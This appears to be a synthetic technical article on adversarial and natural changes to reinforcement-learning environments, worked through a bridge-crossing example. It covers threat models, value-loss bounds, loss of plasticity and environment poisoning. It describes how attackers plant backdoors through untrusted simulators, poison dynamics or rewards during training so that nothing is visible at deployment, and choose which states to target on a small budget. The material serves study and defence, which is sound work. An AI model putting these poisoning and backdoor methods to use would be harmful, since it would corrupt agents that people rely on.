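# Adversarial changes to an environment over time and the failure of learned reinforcement learning policies

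## What an agent learns from its environment, and who can change it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, and the environment responds with a new situation and a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, the agent comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. The learned rule that gives the agent's action in each situation is called a policy. Engineers have used such policies to play Go, steer balloons in the stratosphere, match drivers with riders and suggest code to programmers.

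A policy suits the environment in which the agent learned it. If someone changes that environment, while the agent is learning or afterwards, the policy can fail even though nobody has tampered with the agent itself.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition dynamics. The dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The model also includes a distribution over initial states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

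Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, give the usual definitions of the other terms. A policy π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards when the agent starts in s and follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows its policy from then on. The Bellman equation connects them:

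Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over every possible next state s′.

Every Q-value depends on the environment's transition probabilities, but many agents never estimate those probabilities separately. A "model-free" agent learns its Q-values or its policy directly from experience. When learning ends, it is left with a preference for certain actions, and that preference doesn't change if the probabilities later do.

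### A bridge and a detour

Take a robot that has to reach the far bank of a river. It can cross a bridge, for a reward of 10 if it gets over and −10 if it falls in, or follow a slow, safe detour for a reward of 6. There is one decision per trip, so discounting plays no part. If the robot gets across with probability p, the Q-value of the bridge is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

During training, p is 0.95 and the bridge is worth 9, so the robot learns to take it. Then someone loosens the planks, which lowers p to 0.7 and the bridge's value to 4. A robot with a frozen policy keeps crossing, because nothing in the policy refers to p. Its average reward per trip falls by 5. Any robot would lose 3 of that, since the best remaining route is worth only 6. This robot loses the other 2 because it follows an outdated policy.

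The two routes have the same expected reward at p = 0.8. Damage that leaves p above 0.8 lowers the robot's expected reward, but its policy of crossing the bridge is still correct. At p = 0.85, for example, crossing has an expected reward of 7, which is still more than the other route offers.

The robot has to cross the bridge to find out what it is worth. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest collects no new information about the others. A common remedy is exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random on a small share of trips. Suppose the robot keeps an estimate for each route and, after every trip, moves the estimate for the route it took a tenth of the way towards that trip's reward. One fall lowers the bridge's estimate from 9 to 7.1, and a second fall straight afterwards lowers it to about 5.4, below the detour's. Without exploration, the robot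 now stays on the detour permanently, even if the falls were bad luck or the saboteur has since repaired the planks. If it picks one of the two routes at random on a tenth of its trips, it crosses the bridge about once in 20 trips. After about 40 trips, it has made two safe crossings, which are enough to raise the bridge's estimate above the detour's again.

### Policies that stop learning and policies that do not

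Most deployed agents no longer learn, because engineers usually train a policy offline and freeze it before use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this practice "train-then-fix" in *Position*. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, was trained this way, as were the controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, a type of fusion reactor.

Some commercial systems keep learning while in use. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day, updates its policy from users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. Lyft's matching system adjusts its value estimates in real time from the outcomes of its matches. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning.

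Freezing a policy at deployment stops attackers from teaching it bad habits, but also stops it from adjusting to a weakened bridge. Behdin and colleagues argue that because the world changes, a fixed policy will either degrade or need a human to step in. They therefore reject the claim that fixed policies are safer because engineers can test them exhaustively in advance. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, the fixed policy failed, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance.

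They add, though, that the argument holds only if a reward signal exists and people can trust it. An attacker may well break that condition. If the robot's log records falls as 0 instead of −10, the bridge at p = 0.7 appears to be worth 7, when its true value is 4. A robot that learns from this log keeps crossing, and further experience only reinforces the error. An agent that keeps learning while in use is in effect still in training, so an attacker can still do anything to it that was possible during training.

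### Specifying a threat

Nobody can test a system against tampering in general, so security researchers write a threat model that specifies what the attacker changes and when, what the attacker knows and wants, and what limits the attacker faces. The table lists the main things an attacker can change, using the bridge as an example.

| What changes | On the bridge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Transition dynamics | Someone loosens the planks | The same action leads to more falls |
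| Rewards | Falls enter the log as 0 | A robot that is still learning overrates the bridge |
| Initial states | More trips start with a heavy load | Falls rise, although the bridge is as strong as before for any given load |
| Observations | A false image hides a "bridge closed" sign | The robot crosses when it should not; the bridge stays as it was |
| Other agents | A second robot steps on and shakes the deck | To the first robot, the same as a lower crossing probability |

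*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks slightly differently, into those on the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. An attack on actions replaces the agent's command before it takes effect. Schott and colleagues count this as a change to the dynamics, since the agent's choice no longer has its normal result.

They also distinguish changes by their timing within a single step, using a self-driving car as an example. If the surrounding cars move after the self-driving car has decided to change lanes but before it does so, its manoeuvre is based on their old positions. If they move after the manoeuvre, it at least observes their new positions before its next decision.

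Tampering during training makes the agent learn a wrong policy, while tampering at deployment makes a policy that was learned correctly stop working. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the attacker needs access at both times. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, a 2022 conference tutorial, describes a poisoning phase that hides the behaviour in the policy and a later phase in which the attacker shows the trigger, such as a sticker in the scene.

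Timing also determines which components are worth attacking. Schott and colleagues exclude reward tampering, arguing that the reward function matters only during training. This is true of frozen policies, but not of agents that adapt by reading their own recent history. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the attacker corrupts such agents' rewards at test time.

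Published attacks differ widely in what they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the agent's internals, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker has to work from the agent's behaviour. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the attacker access to the global state and the victims' algorithms. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives the attacker only recordings of someone doing the task safely, and the attacker sends the victim no queries while preparing the attack. White-box attacks are useful as a worst case, but their success is weak evidence about what an outsider could do. For example, a saboteur who does not know the robot's rewards cannot work out that 0.8 is the point to get below.

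An untargeted attacker wants the agent to do badly in any way, while a targeted attacker wants a particular behaviour and may not care how much it harms the agent. For example, someone who collects a toll on the detour could hold p at 0.79 during training, so that the bridge seems worth 5.8 and the robot learns to avoid it. Changing a training environment to plant a chosen policy is called environment poisoning. According to the tutorial, an untargeted attack is formally a targeted attack with a larger target, which is every policy whose value is below some threshold.

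Lost reward is not always the right measure of an attack's success. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* scores an attack by how much it raises safety costs, and its stealth by how well it preserves the victims' reward. An operator who watched only the reward could miss an attack that scored well on both.

**Budget.** An attacker without limits can always win, so results mean little until the budget is clear. Researchers limit different quantities:

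- the size of each change, as in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, where no coordinate of an observation may move by more than a fixed amount ε;
- the number of agents under the attacker's control, which *Vulnerability Analysis* limits alongside the size of the perturbation;
- the share of time steps with a corrupted reward, in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning*;
- the number of corrupted episodes, an episode being one complete run of the task;
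- the speed at which the environment may change.

The larger a change is, the less often an attacker needs to make it. An attacker who can lower p by at most 0.1 cannot make the bridge the worse route. One who can lower p to 0.7 on some crossings must do so on more than 60% of all crossings to bring the average below 0.8. One who can make a fall certain needs to do so on only about 16% of crossings. A claim that an agent withstands "small" changes is therefore incomplete without their frequency.

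### Environment changes and observation attacks

The most important of these distinctions for reading the evidence is between changing the environment and changing what the agent sees of it. In an observation attack, as *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* describes it, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the true observation o, and the policy chooses its action from o + δ. The next state still follows from the true state and that action under the ordinary dynamics P, so only the policy's input is false.

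Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas a change to the dynamics alters the next state directly, whatever the agent decides. Even a change to the dynamics that lasts a single step therefore affects everything after it.

Experiments on observation attacks show how a policy acts when its observations are false but the environment is unchanged. When the attack ends, the agent sees correctly again at the next step. If an attacker weakens a bridge instead, the camera may be accurate and the action still wrong, so cleaning up the sensor data does not help. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations in reinforcement learning, unlike those against an image classifier, compound along a trajectory, and this is true of both kinds of attack. Even so, a number measured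 for one kind should not simply be applied to the other.

The term "environmental attack" can be misleading. In a survey of security and privacy, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) use it for an attack that changes the agent's perception of its surroundings, such as by inserting a false car ahead and to the right. Under the definitions above, that is an observation attack.

During training, tampering with an agent's observations can have the same effect as changing its environment. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) considers an attacker who randomly shuffles the state labels and applies the same shuffle to every observation. The agent then learns the dynamics of an environment that does not exist, as if someone had rebuilt the real one. Because the shuffle is random, the agent cannot reverse it even if it knows the method.

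The same principle applies to the bridge. Suppose p is truly 0.95 or 0.7, with even odds, and the attacker tosses a coin to decide which of the two the robot will experience in training. The training data then contain no information about the real bridge. The robot's best policy is to cross, because at even odds the bridge is worth 6.5 on average. Half the time the real bridge is weak and the robot gets 2 less than it would from the detour, an average loss of 1 per trip. Lu and colleagues prove a bound of this form, in which the loss is at least the probability of a wrong guess about the true dynamics, multiplied by the smallest loss that a wrong policy causes. Here that is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and no better use of the training data can lower it. The bound assumes that the attacker controls everything the agent learns from. A robot that kept learning on the real bridge would collect evidence that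 the attacker doesn't control.

### Tampering and natural drift

Environments also change without anyone intending harm. Behdin and colleagues mention seasons, ageing hardware and new regulations, as well as changes the agent causes, such as a robot wearing down the planks of a bridge by crossing it every day. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) defines model drift as a change in the transition probabilities or the reward structure, without specifying a cause.

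Some changes don't call for a new policy. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes virtual drift, where the observations change but the best action in the same circumstances stays the same, from real drift, where the best action changes too. Its example is a robot that earns a reward for touching a certain object. The drift is virtual if a different object appears, and real if touching the original object starts to bring punishment. Repainting the bridge would be virtual drift, and weakening it past 0.8 would be real drift.

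Researchers model accidents and attacks in much the same way. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) assume that most episodes follow fixed probabilities, while an adversary picks the rewards and transitions in the other C episodes, where C is unknown to the learner. They suggest the model for click fraud and attacks on game-playing agents, but also for patients in clinical trials who do not follow their prescriptions. They note that it is a special case of a model in which the probabilities switch from time to time, since each corrupted episode amounts to a switch away from the fixed probabilities and a switch back. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) also compares work on corrupted environments with work on non-stationary ones, in which the changes are limited in number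 or total size.

A log of a robot's falls from a bridge can look the same whether the planks rotted or someone sawed through them. Unlike rot, an attacker can choose when to act, such as when the robot is carrying something valuable. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning* calls an attacker adaptive if it uses the agent's past interactions. Falls that coincide with valuable loads may reveal an attacker, but a careful attacker can avoid that pattern. Without it, proof of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as an inspection of the planks or a record of who had access to the bridge.

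In *NS-Gym*, a toolkit for simulating changing environments, Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a useful way to describe a change without specifying its cause. They write the dynamics as P(s′ | s, a, θ), where θ is whatever may change, such as how slippery a frozen lake is. On the bridge, θ is the crossing probability p, which either the weather or a saboteur may set. They ask what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change and whether it can know the new value. Detecting a change is often not enough. If the robot learns only that p has dropped, it cannot tell whether p is now 0.85, where it should still cross, or 0.7, where it should not.

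Developers often neglect both causes. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 30 papers, 45.5% of its sample, did not adequately address change over time in their own task. Most often, they failed to account for changes in other actors' behaviour. Some trained a network defender against an attacker who never changed tactics. *SoK* warns that such agents are open to manipulation and that ordinary firewall and software updates can degrade them without any visible sign.

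### Points of access

An attack is worth defending against only if someone is in a position to carry it out. Three kinds of position recur in the literature.

Most robots learn in simulation first, often with software or cloud computing from an outside supplier. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe simulators as a trusted part of the supply chain that few people check. Common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo take actions and return states, while the user's code calculates the reward. A malicious developer can therefore alter the dynamics without seeing the reward, and Rathbun and colleagues showed that changing the dynamics alone is enough to plant a backdoor.

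In a power grid or a factory, sensor readings travel over a network to the controller, and commands travel back. Schott and colleagues cite work in which false readings destabilise a grid's frequency control, and they call interference with commands to actuators a realistic threat. An attacker with access to the network may therefore be able to attack the controller's observations by altering the readings, and change the effective dynamics by altering the commands. If the controller keeps learning, the connection that carries its rewards also needs protection.

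In shared physical spaces, an attacker may not need access to the victim's computers. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives hacked maps and doctored traffic signs as examples from autonomous driving. A doctored sign is a physical object, but it affects the car through the camera, so it belongs with observation attacks in a threat model. In contrast, another driver who brakes hard whenever the autonomous car tries to merge changes the dynamics, and needs only their own car to do it.

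## Estimating how badly a policy fails when its environment changes

In the bridge example, the crossing probability fell from 0.95 to 0.7 and the frozen policy lost 5 points per trip. This loss is the share of trips that now end differently (0.25) times the 20-point difference between a safe crossing and a fall. A standard result extends this calculation to tasks with many steps and gives an upper limit on what a frozen policy can lose.

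### The bound for a frozen policy

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This limit is 100 when γ is 0.99. To measure a change in the transition probabilities, we take each state and sum the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of every possible next state, given the policy's action. We call the largest of these sums e. Any probability that moves from one next state to another is counted twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, so an e of 0.01 means that at most one transition in 200 ends in a different state than it would have before.

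The policy has a value in the old environment and another in the new one, and the Bellman equation holds for both. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

V_old(s) − V_new(s) = γ Σ [P_old(s′) − P_new(s′)] · V_old(s′) + γ Σ P_new(s′) · [V_old(s′) − V_new(s′)],

where both sums run over the next states s′. The sum with the two probabilities is the immediate effect of landing somewhere else. At worst, a probability of e/2 moves from a state worth 1/(1 − γ) to a state worth 0, which costs γe / (2(1 − γ)). The other sum is an average of the same gap one step later. If D is the largest gap in any state, that sum is at most γD. Therefore D ≤ γe / (2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives

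D ≤ γe / (2(1 − γ)²).

At γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the limit is 49.5 out of a possible 100. Changing one transition in 200 could therefore reduce the policy's return by almost half of the maximum.

The factor 1 − γ appears twice because the change can divert the agent at any step, and each diversion can make it lose its reward at all the remaining steps. Roughly the next 100 steps matter at γ = 0.99, but only about 10 matter at γ = 0.9, where the same e reduces the return by at most 0.45 out of a possible 10.

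### When the bound is too pessimistic

Researchers know this result as the simulation lemma, because they first used it to judge values calculated in an imperfect model of an environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual derivation counts some damage more than once. It lets the change divert another e/2 of the probability at every step, even when the agent has already gone astray. They instead track the probability that the agent is still where it would have been without the change. After t steps, this is at least (1 − e/2)^t, and the largest possible loss becomes

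1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e/2)).

The table compares the two formulas at γ = 0.99, where the highest possible value is 100.

| e | Transitions diverted, at most | Usual bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 2,000 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 200 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 40 | 247.5 | 71.2 |

For very small changes, the formulas nearly agree. Once e exceeds about 0.02, the usual bound is larger than the highest possible value, so it is no longer useful to an engineer.

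Lobel and Parr's formula gives the tightest possible limit without knowing more about the task, because they give an example that reaches it. In their example, an agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the change adds a small chance of moving permanently to a state that gives 0. The loss is usually smaller in real tasks, partly because an attacker may not be able to change the states that matter. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the loss as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the policy's own path, so each state counts only as often as the policy visits it. If an attacker can alter only states where the agent spent 2% of its discounted time before the change, the limit of 49.5 shrinks to about 1. An attacker with a small budget should therefore target the states on the agent's usual route,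 and a defender should inspect those states first.

The loss also depends on what the agent does after a diversion. In the two-state example, if the agent could walk back from the worthless state in ten steps, the same 0.005 chance of slipping per step would cause a loss of 4.5 instead of 33.1. An agent that has practised the way back will take it, but one that never reached that state in training may not, because a neural network produces an action for every input, and its actions on inputs unlike those in training are untested. Unfamiliar states can therefore bring the actual loss much closer to the exact worst case, even when they are harmless in themselves. They cannot push the loss above it, because the worst case already allows for a policy that never recovers.

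The bound is of little use for many robots. In a simulator without randomness, each action leads to exactly one next state. If the friction drops slightly, the robot's foot lands a fraction of a millimetre from where it would have landed, which counts as an entirely different state. So e takes its maximum value of 2 and the worst case is 99 out of 100, however small the change in friction. Lobel and Parr cite related work that instead measures the distance between the predicted and actual next states, for systems in which nearby states behave similarly. Without that assumption, an engineer learns more by running the frozen policy at several levels of friction and measuring the loss.

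All these figures compare a policy with its own earlier performance. Someone deciding whether to retrain it needs to compare it with the best policy for the changed environment. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that was optimal before the change falls short of the new best policy by at most twice the bound. This shortfall can be much smaller than the loss. On the weakened bridge, the policy lost 5 points but fell only 2 points short of the new best policy.

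### What it costs to keep up

An agent that keeps learning can in principle recover the lost performance, but it needs data from the changed environment. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen and Luo, 2022) studies agents that must reach a goal at the lowest cost while costs and transition probabilities change between episodes. It measures regret, the agent's total cost above that of the best policy for each episode. In the worst case, regret over K episodes is at least proportional to K^(2/3) times the cube root of the total amount of change. If an attacker keeps changing the environment at a steady rate, the total change grows in proportion to K. Worst-case regret then also grows in proportion to K, so the average loss per episode never falls to zero. In the paper's model, all changes are fixed before learning starts, so an attacker could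 cause this loss without observing the agent.

An agent that knows exactly what has changed must still work out the consequences. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, asked how much computation this takes. They considered an MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. In each round, an adversary picks one action in one state and shifts transition probability from one possible next state to another. The algorithm learns of each change immediately and must update its approximation of the best policy's value.

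Papadimitriou and Peng concluded that in the worst case the average update takes time almost proportional to S × A × H, which is nearly as long as going through the whole problem again. A faster algorithm could not even determine whether the best policy's value had reached H/4 in some round or stayed below H/100 in every round.

The proof turns a search problem into an MDP. The problem is to decide, given two lists of n small sets each, whether any set on the second list is contained in a set on the first. In the MDP, the agent chooses a set from the first list and lands on a random member of it. That member leads to a reward only if it belongs to the current set from the second list. The adversary goes through the second list one set at a time by changing where the members lead. After each set, the value of the best policy shows the largest overlap between that set and any set on the first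 list. Because the sets are small, the adversary needs little more than n changes for the whole list. If the algorithm took much less than n steps per update, it would solve the search problem in much less than n² steps, the time it takes to compare every pair.

Papadimitriou and Peng relied on a conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), to argue that no algorithm can do this. SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with at most k variables each. According to SETH, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n). This would mean that as the conditions get longer, no algorithm would be much faster than trying all 2^n combinations.

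SETH is false because it implies a weaker conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has been refuted. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the weaker conjecture, along with a version that a computer can check (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Anthropic's model Claude also produced a refutation, which *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) cites beside OpenAI's. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) lists both conjectures among those refuted that month.

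The lower bound of Papadimitriou and Peng holds "unless SETH is false", and SETH has been refuted, so the bound no longer rules out a fast way of updating values. Their construction is still correct, and a fast way of updating values would still give a fast way of comparing sets. The converse does not follow, so the refutation does not provide a fast way of updating values. The time an update takes in the worst case remains unknown, and the theorem is no longer proof that a learning agent cannot keep up with small changes.

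Two of their observations don't depend on SETH. The first is that a single change can alter the best action in almost all other states, for instance by making one destination much more valuable. An agent that stores its policy as a table then has to rewrite most of the table.

The other result is positive and applies when the only changes are new actions. An algorithm can then keep its value estimate within ε of the truth using an average computation time of about H⁵/ε³ per new action, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. A new action can raise a state's value but never lower it, so if the algorithm updates other states only when a value has risen noticeably, it does so only a limited number of times. The result would cover opening a ferry beside the bridge but not loosening the planks, because loosening them makes an existing action worse, as sabotage usually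 does.

Papadimitriou and Peng suggest exploring further after each change and restarting from scratch once this stops helping. Without the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), the case for restarting has to rest on experience with real agents. Their analysis does not cover agents that store values in a neural network.

### Networks that stop learning

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error. After long training, a network can become worse at learning from new data, a problem called loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting because the network may still do well on old tasks while failing to learn a new one.

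Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated ant-like robot that had eight joints and earned reward for walking forwards quickly and efficiently. It learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. Every 2 million time steps, the researchers changed the friction between its feet and the floor, so it had to adapt its gait. Averaged over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change in friction and then got worse and worse. Versions of PPO with an added penalty on large weights dropped in performance at each change but then recovered.

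Dohare and colleagues also ran the task for 50 million steps with constant friction. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. A policy can therefore collapse even when its environment stays the same. An attacker may only need to wait until an agent has lost its plasticity, and then make a change that the agent could easily have learned to handle earlier.

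*Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (Karasahin, Wu and Kocer, 2025) found a similar collapse in a simulated drone that had to hover while the wind speed changed every 2 million steps, within a range of 1.5 to 3 metres per second. Standard PPO collapsed after 10 million steps. In test flights after 20 million steps, it succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 88% for PPO with a penalty on large weights and 90% for a version that also adjusted its learning rate. The test flights used only ten starting positions for each policy, so the difference between 88% and 90% means little, but both versions did far better than standard PPO.

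### Proposed causes

In the ant's network, the weights kept growing and most units became dormant (hardly ever active). More recent work has tried to explain why such a network does not recover once it has something new to learn.

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) describes two traps that can limit a network's ability to learn new tasks. A unit can become saturated, so that small changes in its input no longer change its output. Gradient descent then calculates an adjustment of zero for the weights leading into that unit, so they stay the same whatever the new task is. Units can also become copies of each other. They then produce the same output and receive matching adjustments, so they remain copies, and the network has fewer distinct features than its size suggests. The paper proves that ordinary gradient descent cannot leave either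 trap. It also argues that training tends to lead into them, because the compression that helps a network generalize on one task removes variety that it would need for the next.

An experiment tested this by duplicating units in trained networks to enlarge them. The copies stayed identical under standard training. In simple networks, one training step with random noise a hundredth the size of the normal adjustment was enough to start separating them. The copies in a vision transformer, a type of image network, also separated, but only slightly. These networks were not reinforcement learning agents, and the copies were added deliberately, so the experiment is better evidence for why networks stay stuck in this state than for how they reach it.

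Growing weights can slow learning even if no unit is saturated. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the effective learning rate, the size of each adjustment relative to the size of the weights. If the weights grow tenfold, the effective rate falls to a tenth under the common optimizer Adam, and to a hundredth under plain gradient descent. The network keeps its old features and makes only minor corrections to them. When Lyle and colleagues raised the effective rate again, networks resumed learning new features and generalized better, including in reinforcement learning tasks. The increase has to be temporary because fine adjustments need a low rate.

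Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience in which old data dilute the new. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that after k episodes the latest one makes up only 1/k of the buffer, so its contribution to the agent's next adjustment shrinks in the same proportion. If the environment changes after 1,000 episodes, the first episode after the change makes up about a thousandth of the data. The calculation is exact only for the last step of an episode, because at earlier steps the agent's targets also move as its estimates change, which adds to the adjustment.

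The causes may differ between algorithms. PPO learns from fresh data and keeps no long-term buffer, so dilution cannot explain the ant's collapse. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the randomness of a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Most experiments switch tasks abruptly, but *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports a smaller loss of plasticity when the change is gradual. Results from sudden changes in friction or wind may therefore overstate how much slow tampering would harm a network's ability to learn.

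### Learning in a noisy environment

Bordne and Biedenkapp (October 2026) tested whether preserving plasticity helps agents learn under noise in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents for a million steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns Q-values from a replay buffer, on three simulated tasks: a walking humanoid, a running four-legged robot and a simpler two-legged runner. They added random noise to either the agent's observations or its actions. Only the action noise changes the effective dynamics. The observation noise resembles an observation attack, except that no adversary chooses it. The noise level stayed constant within each run, so the study doesn't show how agents respond when an environment changes.

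The study compared plain SAC with three variants. The first reset the agent's networks every 200,000 steps. The second used layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a stable range. The third did both. Each combination ran with five random seeds. To measure plasticity, the researchers added random offsets to a network's outputs and checked how much of the resulting error the network could remove in a fixed number of training steps.

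On the two harder tasks, the variants generally did better than plain SAC. Across all three tasks, the advantage of resets grew as observation noise increased, and resets alone beat resets with layer normalization at every noise level. Resets also helped under action noise, but their advantage did not grow with the noise. On the humanoid task, however, all four versions performed about equally under the strongest observation noise.

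In most of the four-legged robot's runs that did no better than random behaviour, the network had lost nearly all its plasticity, and this happened more often with stronger observation noise. On the easiest task, noise left networks more plastic on average, so low plasticity is not a reliable sign of tampering, or even of a difficult environment.

The worst failures came instead from estimated Q-values growing out of control. Strong observation noise caused this in plain SAC on the four-legged robot, and training never recovered. An agent calculates new Q-values partly from its own earlier estimates, so one overestimate can lead to larger ones. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that loss of plasticity alone tended to cause only gradual declines. Runaway Q-values are also easier to detect than loss of plasticity. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected sum of discounted rewards cannot exceed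 1/(1 − γ), so an operator can tell that estimates far above that limit are wrong without knowing the true values.

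## How changes to a training environment steer what the agent learns

In environment poisoning, an attacker alters the training environment until the policy they want the agent to adopt is the best one there. The agent then finds that policy by ordinary learning. The attack therefore depends on the agent learning well, whereas noise and lost plasticity do harm by preventing that.

The toll collector on the detour, for example, could loosen the bridge's planks while the robot is training and repair them before deployment. A robot with a frozen policy would keep taking the detour, and anyone who then inspected the bridge would find nothing wrong.

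Most early research on poisoning altered the rewards, but an outsider can't always change them. Xu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (2021) that some robots compute their rewards from built-in sensors. The dynamics are often easier for an outsider to influence. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues give the examples of a warehouse, where supply and demand drive the stock levels, and a chatbot whose state is the conversation so far. Anyone who talks to such a chatbot influences its transitions. As Lu and colleagues note, an attacker can also change a setting that controls the dynamics, or replace the whole transition model with a fake of the same form.

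### The smallest change that works

Rakhsha and colleagues treat poisoning as an optimization problem. The attacker chooses a margin ε and a target policy, which names one action for every state. The attacker then looks for the smallest change to the rewards or the transition probabilities that makes the target policy's average reward at least ε higher than that of any other policy. This requires exact knowledge of the original environment, but not of the victim's learning algorithm, as long as that algorithm learns the best policy for the changed environment.

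The margin matters because rewards vary from trip to trip and an agent's estimates contain errors. If the detour is only slightly better than the bridge, a run of safe crossings can make the bridge look better again. Suppose the toll collector wants a margin of 1. The detour is worth 6, so the bridge can be worth at most 5, and 20p − 10 ≤ 5 gives p ≤ 0.75. Rakhsha and colleagues count moved probability twice, as the simulation lemma does, so lowering p from 0.95 to 0.75 counts as a change of 0.4. Lowering it only to 0.79 would count as a change of 0.32, but the margin would shrink to 0.2.

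The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states. An environment with 100 states and two actions in each has 2^100 policies, or about 10^30, and the target policy has to outperform all the others. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the policies that differ from the target in a single state, which in this example number 100.

To see why, suppose the target policy earns more reward than each of these neighbours. Then changing its action in any single state doesn't improve it, so it is optimal. Now take a rival that differs from the target in several states. Since the rival earns less, switching at least one of those states back to the target's action must raise its reward. Repeating this step produces better and better rivals until one differs from the target in only one state. The best rival is therefore always a neighbour, so if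 the target beats every neighbour by some margin, it beats every other policy by at least that margin. The proof assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state.

### Why rewards are easier to poison than dynamics

An attacker who can set rewards freely can always succeed. They leave the rewards for the target's actions alone and lower the others until the target wins. For action a in state s, the necessary reduction is

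(neighbour's average reward − target's average reward + ε) / μ(s),

or zero if this number is negative. The neighbour here is the policy that takes a in s and otherwise follows the target, and μ(s) is the share of its time that it spends in s. If it is there on only a tenth of its steps, each reward must fall ten times as far to have the same effect on the average. The robot faces its one decision on every trip, so μ is 1 and the bridge's reward has to fall by 9 − 6 + 1 = 4.

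Reward poisoning is always possible only if rewards have no limits. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that it can be impossible when rewards must stay within a fixed range. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterizes when it is possible in linear MDPs, a class of environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features.

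An attacker can only change the dynamics within limits, because a probability can't go below 0 and the agent can only be sent to states that exist. The rewards matter too. If every state and action brought the same reward, no change to the dynamics could make one policy better than another. If falling off the bridge only got the robot wet and still brought a reward of 5.5, crossing would be worth at least 5.5 however loose the planks were, and the attacker couldn't achieve a margin of 1.

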